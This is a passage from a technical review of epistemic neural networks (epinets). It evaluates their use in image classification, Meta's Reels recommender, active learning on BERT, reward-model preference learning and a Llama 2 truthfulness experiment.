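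The epinet was almost as accurate as the full ensemble, but its probabilities were clearly worse. It achieved 97% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy over the single network, but 55% of the gain in Brier score and 38% of the gain in marginal log-loss. A single network with LoRA, which trains small added matrices inside the transformer, was about as accurate as the epinet and much better calibrated, without using an index. For ordinary predictions, how developers adapt the base network can matter more than whether they add an uncertainty head.

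These results agree only partly with those of the epinet's inventors. Osband and colleagues found almost no change in marginal predictions on ImageNet, whereas accuracy rose by three percentage points in the test by Mühlematter and colleagues. The rise could be due to the epinet itself or to a difference in training, and the comparison does not separate the two. More importantly, Mühlematter and colleagues scored only marginal predictions, not joint ones, so their test neither confirms nor contradicts the inventors' main claim.

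They also tested whether the models gave lower confidence to images from other datasets. The epinet's AUROC was 0.774 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.786 for house numbers, slightly better than the single network's 0.756 and 0.764. The full ensemble scored 0.790 and 0.748. LoRA-Ensemble was well ahead of the epinet on both, with 0.821 and 0.899. Confidence was the highest average probability, so this test did not use the spread across z either.

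### Recommending new videos on Facebook

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* tests the epinet on simulated decision problems. The epinet had the lowest regret among the methods tested on a bandit with 1,000 actions, and it performed about as well as large ensembles on a suite of reinforcement-learning tasks. Across methods, bandit performance correlated with the quality of joint predictions (0.73) but not of marginal ones (−0.01).

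*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a live test on Reels, Facebook's short-video service. A recommender has little information about a new video. If its first estimate is too low, it never shows the video, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Feedback is also sparse, since only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like.

In Meta's system, one network turns a user's features into four vectors of 128 numbers, and another turns a video's features into one such vector. The four user vectors correspond to likes, shares, viewing time and a "watch score" that mainly records whether someone watched a video to the end or for at least 20 seconds. The system joins the user vectors, the video vector and their products into a list of 1,152 numbers. An ordinary network and an epinet both take this list as input, and the system adds their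 outputs. Each has two hidden layers, of 384 and 256 units, and the epinet's index has five numbers.

The system recommends videos by Thompson sampling. It draws one z and proposes the videos with the highest predicted watch scores under that z. A later stage ranks these proposals together with those from other sources, so users see only some of them.

The test lasted five days, with about 12 million users in each group. The control group's system recommended the videos that its single best estimate ranked highest. Jeon and colleagues counted an "impression" each time a video was on screen for at least a quarter of a second, and measured the results on videos with fewer than 10,000 impressions. The epinet system produced 17% more impressions overall and shifted them towards the newest videos. Likes per impression rose most for videos with few impressions, and users completed more of the videos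 they saw. Watch scores also improved, but less clearly.

The test does not show how much of the gain was due to the epinet. The control system lacked both the epinet and the ordinary network beside it, so some or all of the gain could have come from the extra capacity to match users with videos. A control with the ordinary network alone would have separated the two explanations. Oddly, the watch score improved least clearly, even though it was the only signal the epinet was trained on.

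Exploration should help mainly by producing better training data, but both systems trained hourly on a shared pool of data, and the epinet system contributed only a tiny part of it. Jeon and colleagues argue that the vectors for different users were distinct enough to prevent much leakage or dilution, but they do not test this by giving each group its own data.

The researchers also left out ensembles because of the compute they require, and did not check whether the spread was larger for newer videos. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, and outsiders cannot rerun the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that an epinet can run in a very large live system, but weaker evidence that its uncertainty estimates caused the improvement.

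### What carries over to language models

The saving in computation is the result that applies most directly to language models. The ImageNet results also show that a narrow head can improve joint predictions over 1,000 classes, though a language model's vocabulary is dozens of times larger.

A head on a language model is less certain to outperform a large ensemble. The ResNets in the ImageNet ensembles each started from their own random weights, whereas fine-tuned copies of a language model would normally start from the same pretrained weights. The members of Mühlematter and colleagues' full ensemble also started from the same pretrained weights. Their test most resembles the language setting, and the ensemble gave better probabilities than the epinet. It is unknown whether the epinet would have given better joint predictions in that test.

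The amount of noise also varies far more between inputs with text than with photographs. The word after "the capital of France is" is nearly certain, for example, while the first word of a story could be almost anything. Osband and colleagues found that the bootstrap did not help in their experiments, but because of this variation, an epinet trained without it may do worse on text than on photographs.

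Meta's recommender can also tolerate more error in the spread than a warning system could. If the spread is somewhat too large, the recommender wastes some impressions on poor videos, and if it is too small, the system learns more slowly. In a warning system, the same errors would cause false alarms or missed warnings. Lu and colleagues' tests of the ImageNet epinets on altered and unfamiliar photographs are more relevant to warning systems.

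## Choosing which examples to label: the experiment on BERT

In *active learning*, a model starts with a pool of unlabelled inputs and chooses which ones people should label. Researchers then measure its performance on held-out examples after a given number of labels. Choosing well depends on telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart. The model learns little from a label for an input that is merely ambiguous, but a label for an input it has yet to learn can improve its predictions on that input and similar ones.

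Suppose the model assigns two labels equal probability on one input at every value of the index z. On a second input, it gives the first label a probability of 95% at three-fifths of the values and 5% at the rest, which averages to 59%. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.69 nats for the first input and 0.68 for the second, so choosing the input with the highest entropy would select the first, which is ambiguous. The information gain is zero for the first input and 0.48 nats for the second, so choosing the input where predictions differ most across values of z would select the second, which the model can learn from.

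Saving labels is only an indirect test of an uncertainty estimate. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) that the ideal score for choosing an example to label is how much its label would reduce the retrained model's error on all inputs, whereas epistemic uncertainty concerns the error at one input. A garbled sentence unlike anything else in the pool may deserve a high uncertainty score, but the model would learn little about other sentences from its label. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on image datasets in which several people had labelled each picture. The methods ranked differently on active learning than on detecting unfamiliar images, so a head that saves labels is not necessarily good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

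### Scoring 40 candidates to train on four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (first posted in 2022), Osband and colleagues compared five ways of scoring inputs. The uniform score is the same for every input, so the choice is random. The entropy and margin scores use only the average prediction. Entropy favours inputs whose predictions are spread over the labels, and margin favours inputs whose two most probable labels are nearly tied. The variance and BALD (information gain) scores measure how much the predictions disagree across z.

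Each training step on BERT had four parts:

1. Draw 40 candidates at random from the training set, without looking at their labels.
2. Compute the score of each candidate.
3. Reveal the labels of the four with the highest scores.
4. Train on those four examples, using ten draws of z.

The system could pick an example whose label it had already seen, so each step used between zero and four new labels. Many active-learning studies score the whole pool and pick one example at a time. Osband and colleagues scored 40 examples and picked four at each step because this ran faster on their hardware, and they did not claim that the procedure was the best possible.

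BERT has to process ten inputs for every one it trains on, so it is important that the head uses little compute. Scoring 40 candidates with an epinet takes 40 passes through BERT, whereas an ensemble of ten complete BERT models would need 400.

Because the system scores each candidate separately, the top four could all provide the same information. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found that BALD tends to fill a batch with redundant examples. When they also rewarded variety among the prompts, their method needed 33% fewer preference labels than random selection on one dataset and 68% fewer on another. The random draw of 40 probably limits the problem for BERT, since near-duplicates will rarely appear in the same draw.

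### A synthetic test with 200 examples

Osband and colleagues first tried the method on a small problem from the Neural Testbed. It had 200 training examples, each with ten input dimensions and one of two labels. At each step, the system scored all 200 candidates and trained on one. The researchers measured the log-likelihood on 1,000 test examples and averaged the results over ten random seeds, each with its own problem.

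The epinet matched a tuned baseline with far fewer labels. Choosing examples by BALD and by variance performed almost equally well. Entropy and margin did significantly worse, both with an epinet and with an ordinary network. Among the methods that chose by variance, the epinet did best, followed by an ensemble and then dropout. Osband and colleagues call the problem "extremely simplified". Like the earlier testbed problems, it also suited the epinet's prior.

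### Half the labels on GLUE

GLUE is a collection of tasks that test how well a model understands English. Osband and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on each of its eight classification tasks. The largest, MNLI, is the three-label sentence-pair task described earlier.

They compared the epinet with an ordinary BERT trained on random subsets, from 1% of each training set up to all of it. For each subset size, they tried three batch sizes and six learning rates, with three runs of each combination. They kept the best combination and chose, in hindsight, the best stopping point within ten passes through the data. With 12 subset sizes, this took 648 training runs per task.

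On average, the epinet matched this baseline's performance on the full training set with half as many labels. The average is a geometric mean, so a fourfold reduction on one task and no reduction on another would average to a twofold reduction. Variance and BALD again gave nearly the same results.

The epinet's final accuracy was also better than the baseline's, which had not happened in the synthetic test. More labels can't explain this, because the baseline had all of them. The likely reason is that the system spent more of its training on examples it had not yet mastered. A system can therefore do better in this experiment by choosing well what to train on, as well as what to label.

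On MNLI, an ordinary BERT that chose examples by entropy or margin sometimes learned faster at first, but it levelled off below the baseline at all three learning rates the researchers tried. They therefore counted the number of labels it needed to match the baseline as infinite. This makes its average over all the tasks infinite too, although both scores saved labels on some of the other tasks.

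### Where the gain came from

Osband and colleagues also varied the network and the selection rule separately on MNLI:

| Network | Choice of examples | Accuracy compared with the full-data baseline |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with epinet | Random, with the baseline's training and tuning | About the same |
| BERT with epinet | Random, in the step-by-step procedure | Lower after one pass through the data |
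| BERT alone | Entropy or margin | Lower |
| BERT with epinet | Entropy or margin | Higher |
| BERT with epinet | Variance | Highest |

The first two rows show that adding an epinet does not by itself improve accuracy. Random selection also did much worse than variance or BALD across the other GLUE tasks, and on many of them it never reached the baseline. The epinet was the same in these runs, so the difference must come from the choice of examples.

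It is less clear how much of the gain depends on measuring disagreement across z. With an epinet, entropy and margin also beat the baseline, although they use only the prediction averaged over z. Osband and colleagues explain that MNLI has no noisy labels, so the inputs with uncertain average predictions are mostly the ones the model has yet to learn. But they also suggest that entropy and margin failed with BERT alone because those scores favour noisy examples, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. The most direct evidence for the epistemic score is the advantage of variance over entropy in the same network, which is smaller than the advantage in the headline comparison.

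### Ensembles and dropout

Choosing examples by variance also reduced the number of labels needed with ensembles and dropout, though both did worse than the epinet on MNLI. The ensemble result contrasts with an earlier study by Gleave and Irving, which found no benefit from this kind of selection for reward models.

Both methods needed some tuning. Of five dropout rates, only 0.1 matched the baseline in all three runs. Among ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 members, the ensemble of ten needed the fewest labels on average. The comparison may have been unfair to the largest ensemble, because each step used ten draws of z and so could train at most a third of its members.

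Osband and colleagues prefer the epinet because it takes much less computation. It does take much less than dropout throughout BERT or an ensemble of complete models. But they describe all their networks as branching from BERT's last hidden layer, and an ensemble of heads built that way would take little more computation than an epinet.

### Strengths and limits of the design

The baseline was hard to beat because Osband and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings and then picked the best stopping point by looking at the test results, which developers with 10% of the labels could not do. They intended it as an upper limit for any method that does not choose its data, so the twofold saving may understate the benefit over ordinary fine-tuning.

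The researchers did only three runs per task, and their error bars extend just one standard error either side of the average. If results are normally distributed, a range that wide contains the true average only about 58% of the time. The overall figure is less noisy because it combines eight tasks, but a small difference between methods on a single task is weak evidence that one is better.

The researchers tuned the selective methods on MNLI and reused the settings on the other tasks. The MNLI result may therefore somewhat overstate how well the methods work, and the other tasks are a fairer test because their settings were chosen in advance. This matters in practice because developers can't tune an active-learning method on a new problem without the labels the method is supposed to save, as Ghose and Nguyen (2024) note in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*.

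BERT has 110 million parameters, which was already small for a language model when the study appeared. The epinet's inventors ran the study themselves and made their code public, so others can repeat the experiment.

### Later tests

A twofold saving is large for active learning on text. Ghose and Nguyen tested 350 combinations of dataset, model, selection rule and batch size, three times each. None used an epinet. Non-random rules did worse than random choice in 51.8% of measurements. With RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, they did worse only 7.7% of the time, but their average gain over random choice in F1, a measure of classification accuracy, was about 1%. Such a gain can still save many labels, because accuracy rises slowly once a model has learned most of a task.

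Kubík and colleagues came closest to an independent replication. They used their four BERT-type models to classify the sentiment of texts, with datasets of 851 to 30,000 examples, and ran each setting three times. On average over many settings, models with an epinet improved F1 by 2.39% over ordinary fine-tuning and used 87.6% of the data, while models without one improved it by 1.89% and used 90.7%. The gains for BALD, entropy and variance were almost equal, at 2.32%, 2.28% and 2.26%.

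These results suggest that the epinet helps slightly, but they give little reason to prefer epistemic scores to entropy. They don't refute the twofold saving, because several settings selected 75% of the available examples in the first round, so they could not have halved the number of labels. The best model for each language also relied on grouping similar texts and other changes to how examples were selected, such as taking fewer in later rounds or drawing them partly at random, so its gains do not come from the uncertainty score alone.

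In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested the wider idea on a much larger model, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which takes images and text. The task was to pick the formula for a graphed function from four options. Training began with ten labelled examples, and each method chose ten more after every round. Most methods that chose by BALD, including ensembles and dropout, had a lower log-loss than single networks that chose by entropy. The exception was the Laplace method, which estimates uncertainty from the curvature of the loss around one trained network.

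Samplawski and colleagues did not include an epinet, and their comparison changed both the network and the selection rule, so some of the improvement may come from averaging several predictions rather than from choosing better examples. They also found that many common language tasks leave little room for such savings. On one set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, because the pretrained model already answered most of them correctly. On a logic task, it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%. Choosing which examples to label is likely to matter most on tasks like this one, where the pretrained model does poorly.

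As of late 2026, no published study appears to have used an epinet to choose labels for a model with billions of parameters. The closest example is the reward model on Gemma, which uses an ensemble of heads. With it, Asghari and colleagues matched the results of a conventional method that used 200,000 simulated human choices, while using fewer than 20,000 themselves. Their system chose which responses to compare but not which prompts to use, and part of its gain came from updating the models after every batch.

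## Learning from human preferences: experiments on reward models

Human preferences take a long time to collect. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. A reward model could need far fewer comparisons if its uncertainty helped identify the most useful ones. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement within an ensemble did not help identify them, but two later studies at Google DeepMind reported needing only about a tenth as many comparisons.

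### Fine-tuned copies of one language model

Gleave and Irving used people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They built ensembles from small versions of DeepMind's Gopher model, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialised output layer. They fine-tuned every layer of each copy separately and also used the bootstrap, dropping a random half of the comparisons for each member.

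In the active-learning test, a 417-million-parameter version had a pool of 92,858 comparisons with hidden labels. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons from the pool and revealed the label of one, until it had 4,096 labels. The baseline chose that one at random. Two other methods chose the comparison with the average prediction closest to 50/50, or the one on which the members' predictions varied most. A third, a form of Thompson sampling, chose the one to which a randomly picked member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, no method did significantly better than random choice.

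The problem could have been the uncertainty estimates or how the system used them. To check the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them calculate each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and was highest, at 0.36, with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

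Gleave and Irving consider this correlation of 0.36 weak, since it explains only 13% of the variation in error. But even a perfect estimate of the variance would have a correlation well below 1, because a variance gives the typical size of an error, not its size on a particular comparison. If errors follow bell curves and two-thirds of the variances lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median, the correlation between the true variance and the squared error would be roughly 0.4. The largest ensembles may therefore have been better than a correlation of 0.36 suggests.

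Gleave and Irving think the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, but this also leaves the members little room to differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead, or building uncertainty into pretraining. They did not test their explanation by comparing their ensembles with separately pretrained ones.

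They also tested the Reddit-trained models on 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles, and active learning again brought no significant benefit. The switch to news seems to have been a mild change, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full set agreed with 64.8% of human choices on Reddit posts and 65.9% on news. Both percentages are low, so noise in the labels may have hidden a small benefit from active learning.

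### Infomax and double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla and colleagues chose from newly generated responses instead of existing comparisons. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the system sent two of them to a rater. The usual practice, which they call passive exploration, is to pick the two at random.

*Infomax* looks for the pair on which the heads disagree most:

1. Draw 30 values of the index z and score all 100 responses at each.
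2. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, convert the two scores at each z into the probability that a rater would prefer the first response.
3. Calculate the variance of that probability across the draws of z.
4. Send the pair with the highest variance.

*Double Thompson sampling* looks for two responses that could each be the best:

1. Draw one z and take the response with the highest score.
2. Draw another z and take the response with the highest score under that one.
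3. If both draws give the same response, repeat the second draw up to 30 times, then pick the second response at random.

The two methods can choose very different pairs. Suppose there are only four responses and two heads:

| Response | Score from head 1 | Score from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

One head gives A a 73% chance of beating B, and the other gives it 27%. For C against D, the chances are 95% and 5%. Infomax selects C and D because the heads disagree more about that pair, even though both score C and D far below A and B. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B because each is the best response under one of the heads. Comparing C and D would do little to help the system find the best response.

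### Ten heads on Gemini Nano

Each round of the experiment used 32 prompts from a public dataset of requests for help. The system sent one pair of responses per prompt to a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. The ten heads then trained on up to 3,200 of the rater's most recent choices. To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and, for each prompt, picked the response that the trained reward model scored highest. The *win rate* is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers this response to a single ordinary one from Nano.

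Double Thompson sampling did best. It matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000 choices using only about a tenth as many, and its advantage grew with the amount of data. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept reducing uncertainty about responses that were already clearly poor, like C and D in the example.

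Double Thompson sampling saves human effort but requires more computation. Passive exploration generates two responses per prompt, or 60,000 for 30,000 choices. Double Thompson sampling generates 100 per prompt, or about 300,000 for its roughly 3,000 choices. The extra computation is worthwhile only if human time is the main expense.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested *Boltzmann exploration*, which uses a single reward network and favours responses with high scores. It was the best method they found that did not use uncertainty estimates, but double Thompson sampling clearly beat it. They credit the uncertainty estimates for the difference. However, double Thompson sampling also used ten networks instead of one, and an average of ten may score responses more accurately, which could explain some of the gain.

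A separate experiment checked the uncertainty estimates by training both kinds of reward model on 40,000 choices. Their marginal log-loss was similar, but the model with ten heads had a much lower joint log-loss under dyadic sampling. The simulator supplies a probability for every comparison, so this test avoids the problem that ImageNet records only one label per image. The result is good evidence that disagreement between the heads contains information about preferences. It does not show how close the estimates are to ideal, because a single network is easy to beat on joint log-loss.

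### A hundred heads on Gemma

The experiment on Nano improved only the choice among responses, while the model that wrote them stayed the same. Asghari and colleagues also trained Gemma to write better responses, using the reward model's scores. They compared four procedures:

- Offline training collects all the choices between responses from the original Gemma, then trains the reward model and finally Gemma.
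- Periodic training repeats this process after every 25,600 choices, each time collecting new responses from the latest version of Gemma.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 choices. For each prompt, Gemma writes 16 responses and the system asks about two of them at random.
- Information-directed exploration adds 100 heads to online training and asks about the pair, out of 120 possible pairs, on which the heads disagree most.

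The last procedure selects pairs in the same way as infomax. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between the responses in each pair. It also scored the results on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate was the average probability that it preferred the trained model's response to the original Gemma's.

The tenfold saving in choices over offline training, reached at just under 20,000 choices, combines the benefits of the heads and of online training. Comparing information-directed exploration with ordinary online training isolates the effect of the heads fairly well, because both used 16 candidates and similar update rules. The heads were larger than the linear layer in the ordinary reward model, but enlarging that layer did not improve the other procedures. Information-directed exploration had a higher win rate, so the heads seem to help. However, Asghari and colleagues plot the difference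 without stating how many choices online training needed to reach the same win rate, so the heads' share of the tenfold saving is unclear.

The system also trains Gemma on the pairs it selects, so some of the benefit may come from giving Gemma more varied examples, as well as from giving the reward model more informative ones.

It is also unclear why infomax worked so well here after doing worse than double Thompson sampling on Nano. One possibility is that Gemma's responses, unlike Nano's, improved during training, which left fewer poor candidates for infomax to waste choices on.

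### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues project that the saving would grow to 1,000-fold, with a million choices matching a billion under offline training. They did not run experiments at that scale. They fitted the win rate w after n choices with the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b)

where the constants a and b differ between procedures. They had 200,000 training prompts and asked about each one once. The projection therefore requires the curve for information-directed exploration to hold for at least five times as many choices as they collected, and the curve for offline training for at least 5,000 times as many.

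The projection is also sensitive to b, which determines how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. For the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The win rate also may not keep approaching 100%, since every method in the experiment on Nano eventually levelled off.

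Asghari and colleagues illustrate which response pairs the heads select with a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The heads disagreed least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most on "positive" and "Neutral." This is encouraging, because asking a person to choose between two wordings of the same answer would be a waste. But the reward model had not yet been trained on preferences, so the example shows that Gemma's features differ more between meanings than between wordings, not that the heads had learned which questions were still unresolved.

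The experiment would be hard to repeat exactly because the prompts come from an internal collection, and Asghari and colleagues state that they did not aim to give enough detail to reproduce their results.

### Tests by other groups

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of active selection more directly. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with an existing reward model as the rater. Their system, SEA, put an ensemble of heads on a frozen transformer and updated the language model online. It needed between a fifth and a half as many choices as online training on randomly sampled pairs. Both procedures were online, so this saving does not include the benefit of online training.

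SEA also trains the language model on extra labels that its own heads produce. Liu and colleagues tested the smallest model with and without each component. Active selection improved the results even without the extra labels, and also when both versions being compared had heads and used them to choose the final response. This is the clearest evidence that the gain comes from choosing which pairs to label, and not merely from having several heads.

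They also compared three rules for choosing a pair of responses. One resembles infomax and another is double Thompson sampling. The third picks the first response by Thompson sampling, then picks the second so that the heads disagree as much as possible about which of the two is better. This third rule produced the best language model for a given number of choices, followed by the rule that resembles infomax. Double Thompson sampling came last, though it had come first in the experiment on Nano. Liu and colleagues explain that it tends to pair two similarly good responses, from which the language model learns little. But it produced the best responses during training, which matters if the raters are ordinary users of a chatbot.

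Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got worse results from both infomax and double Thompson sampling. They collected responses from 30 language models to each of about 60,000 prompts and used an ensemble of heads to choose one pair per prompt. A large language model judged which response was better. They then trained separate eight-billion-parameter models on the selected pairs and measured the improvement over the untrained starting point. For the fine-tuned language model, this was the average gain on four benchmarks, and for the reward model it was the gain on one:

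| Rule for choosing pairs | Fine-tuned language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences smaller than 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as insignificant. By that standard, infomax was worse than random choice for the language model and about equal to it for the reward model. Double Thompson sampling was worse than random choice for both.

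The two new rules did much better. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs a response that could be the best with one that could be the worst. DeltaUCB takes the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the widest margin. Both favour pairs that differ greatly in quality, which make clearer training examples. Pairing the responses that the judge rated best and worst did almost as well without any uncertainty estimate, but this required judging all 30 responses. The success of the new rules is therefore better evidence for choosing pairs that differ in quality than for using epistemic uncertainty.

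The poor result for infomax is also only partial evidence against the version used on Nano and Gemma. Melikidze and colleagues calculated a separate range of scores for each response and did not keep track of which head gave which score. Suppose one head gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and −1. Both heads predict that raters will prefer the first response 73% of the time, so the original infomax would measure no disagreement. If each range extends one standard deviation either side of the average, the method in *ActiveUltraFeedback* would give a range of 27% to 95% for that probability. A penalty that keeps scores near zero reduces this error, but the method still does not use joint predictions.

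The training method also matters. The table shows results for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With two alternative methods, random choice and double Thompson sampling did far better than before, but only with large amounts of data.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares random and active selection in online direct preference optimisation, with the same number of labels for each. The active method uses the language model's own uncertainty and the difference between reward scores, not an ensemble of heads. With strong pretrained models, even randomly chosen candidates are varied and relevant, so active selection may help less.

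### Can members with the same pretraining disagree usefully?

The later results count against at least the simplest form of Gleave and Irving's explanation. If shared pretraining alone made disagreement useless, the heads on Nano should have done worse, because they shared every feature, while each of Gleave and Irving's members had its own fine-tuned copy of the whole network.

One difference is that the later systems used a constraint to keep their heads from converging during training. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Liu and colleagues penalised movement away from the random initial weights, and Asghari and colleagues added fixed prior networks. Gleave and Irving relied on random output layers and the bootstrap. Their ensemble members may have converged because they lacked such a constraint, rather than because they shared a pretrained model. Testing this would require training the same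 ensemble with and without the constraint and using each version to select from the same comparisons.

The number of ensemble members is a less likely explanation. Gleave and Irving's correlation was still rising at 42 members, and they speculate that thousands might be enough. But on Nano the benefit levelled off at around ten heads, and Liu and colleagues also obtained savings with an ensemble.

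The tasks also differed in a way that favoured the later studies. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on comparisons much like those in the pool, so a random sample suited the test well. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured whether the reward model could find the best of 100 responses. A random pair includes that response only 2% of the time, so passive exploration collects little information about the strongest candidates. Boltzmann exploration can correct some of this mismatch by favouring responses with high scores, without estimating uncertainty.

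Active selection can reduce the number of labels needed even when the pool is fixed. Melo and colleagues needed fewer labels when they rewarded variety among the prompts. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a model that scores the individual steps of a solution. Training on 256,000 actively selected examples gave significantly better results than training on the same number chosen at random from a pool of more than a million. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also selects from a fixed set of preference pairs and improves on other selection rules, though by less over the stronger ones. Gleave and Irving scored each comparison separately and did not reward variety, so redundant choices may have contributed to their negative result.

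The systems also ranked different things. On Nano and Gemma, the system ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, so it did not matter if the heads disagreed too much or too little on that prompt as a whole. Gleave and Irving's system had to rank comparisons about different Reddit posts, so the size of the disagreement had to be comparable across inputs. A warning system for unfamiliar questions also needs this, so the savings on Nano and Gemma are weak evidence of how well their heads would flag such questions.

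Gleave and Irving's active-learning test used human choices, while SEA, *ActiveUltraFeedback* and the studies on Nano and Gemma all used models as raters. In the Nano and Gemma studies, the simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which the heads also assume. Human raters may depart from it, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The simulators also came from the same company as the models they judged, and similar pretraining may have made the simulated preferences easier to learn.

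Simulated choices do not guarantee good uncertainty estimates, however, since Gleave and Irving found their weak correlation using simulated labels. When Liu and colleagues replaced their usual rater with GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, SEA still learned fastest, but the results varied more and the two rival active methods swapped ranks. The tenfold savings on Nano and Gemma may therefore be larger or smaller with human raters.

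## Next-token prediction and false statements: the experiment on Llama 2

The heads on reward models score complete responses. To flag a false statement while a chatbot is writing it, a head would have to work on next-token prediction, as the chatbot does. Verma and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained an epinet for this task on top of Llama 2 7B and tested whether it made the model's answers more truthful. It did not, and after longer training the answers were clearly worse.

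### Why tokens are harder than labels

BERT's head had three output labels, while Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Verma and colleagues used about 67,000 tokens of training text, roughly two per vocabulary entry. Common words make up most of any text, so most entries could have appeared rarely or never.

Text can also have many acceptable continuations. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, give the example of "Vänern is", which many words could follow, whereas "Vänern is the largest lake in" largely determines the next word.

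A single answer can involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to say something about digit 5641 of π. The model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it does not know the digit, or because it could just as truthfully have said that the digit is odd. An epinet's information gain does not distinguish variation across z at the first word of the answer, which would mostly concern phrasing, from variation at the digit itself, which would concern the fact.

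### How Verma and colleagues trained the head

The epinet adds its output to logits from DoLa, a decoding method based on evidence that a transformer's later layers hold more of its factual knowledge. At each token, DoLa computes next-token probabilities from several earlier layers and picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. It then divides the last layer's probabilities by that layer's, keeping only tokens that are fairly likely according to the last layer. Suppose the next word should be the capital of Australia. The last layer gives Sydney 45% and Canberra 40%, and the earlier layer gives them 40% and 10%. The ratios are about 1.1 for Sydney and 4 for Canberra, so Canberra's probability is 78% after the ratios are rescaled to sum to 100%.

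Verma and colleagues kept Llama 2 frozen and trained only the epinet's 22 million learnable parameters, about 0.3% as many as Llama 2 has. They used 600 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. They chose C4 because they understood it to be part of Llama 2's pretraining data, so any improvement would come from better joint predictions and not from new information. They dropped the first fifth of each passage as uninformative. Their software held every training example in memory at once, which limited them to 66,560 tokens, or about one token for every 330 trained parameters.

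Before using real text, the researchers trained heads on up to about 42,500 randomly generated tokens and took the falling loss as a sign that the method could work. But random tokens contain no pattern, so a head can only memorise them. If each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary is equally likely, no model can get its average loss on new random tokens below ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats.

The target for real text had the same problem. Verma and colleagues treated training as complete once the loss settled below 0.1 nats per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct token. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) use a range of 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte for the part of the loss on recent web text that no model could remove. At roughly four bytes per token, that is at least 1 nat per token, so a head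 can reach 0.1 only by memorising the passages.

### Scores on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. It has two multiple-choice versions. According to Verma and colleagues, MC1 questions have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, while MC2 questions have equal numbers of each. Guessing would therefore score about 0.25 on MC1 and 0.5 on MC2. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

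| System | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.285 | 0.434 |
| Llama 2 with DoLa | 0.312 | 0.621 |
| With DoLa and the epinet, after 1 epoch | 0.313 | 0.611 |
| With DoLa and the epinet, after 50 epochs | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| With DoLa and the epinet, after 100 epochs | 0.273 | 0.385 |

After one epoch, the gain on MC1 was a single question, and the epinet had probably changed the predictions very little. After 50 epochs, the system answered about 50 fewer MC1 questions correctly than DoLa alone, which put it at the level of guessing. After 100, it did worse than unmodified Llama 2 on both versions of the test.

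Verma and colleagues blame overfitting, arguing that 600 passages were too few and too uniform. They report that every head they tried behaved similarly. The loss target and the number of parameters both support this explanation. A standard precaution is to stop training when the loss on held-out text starts to rise, as Ahdritz and colleagues did with their small networks.

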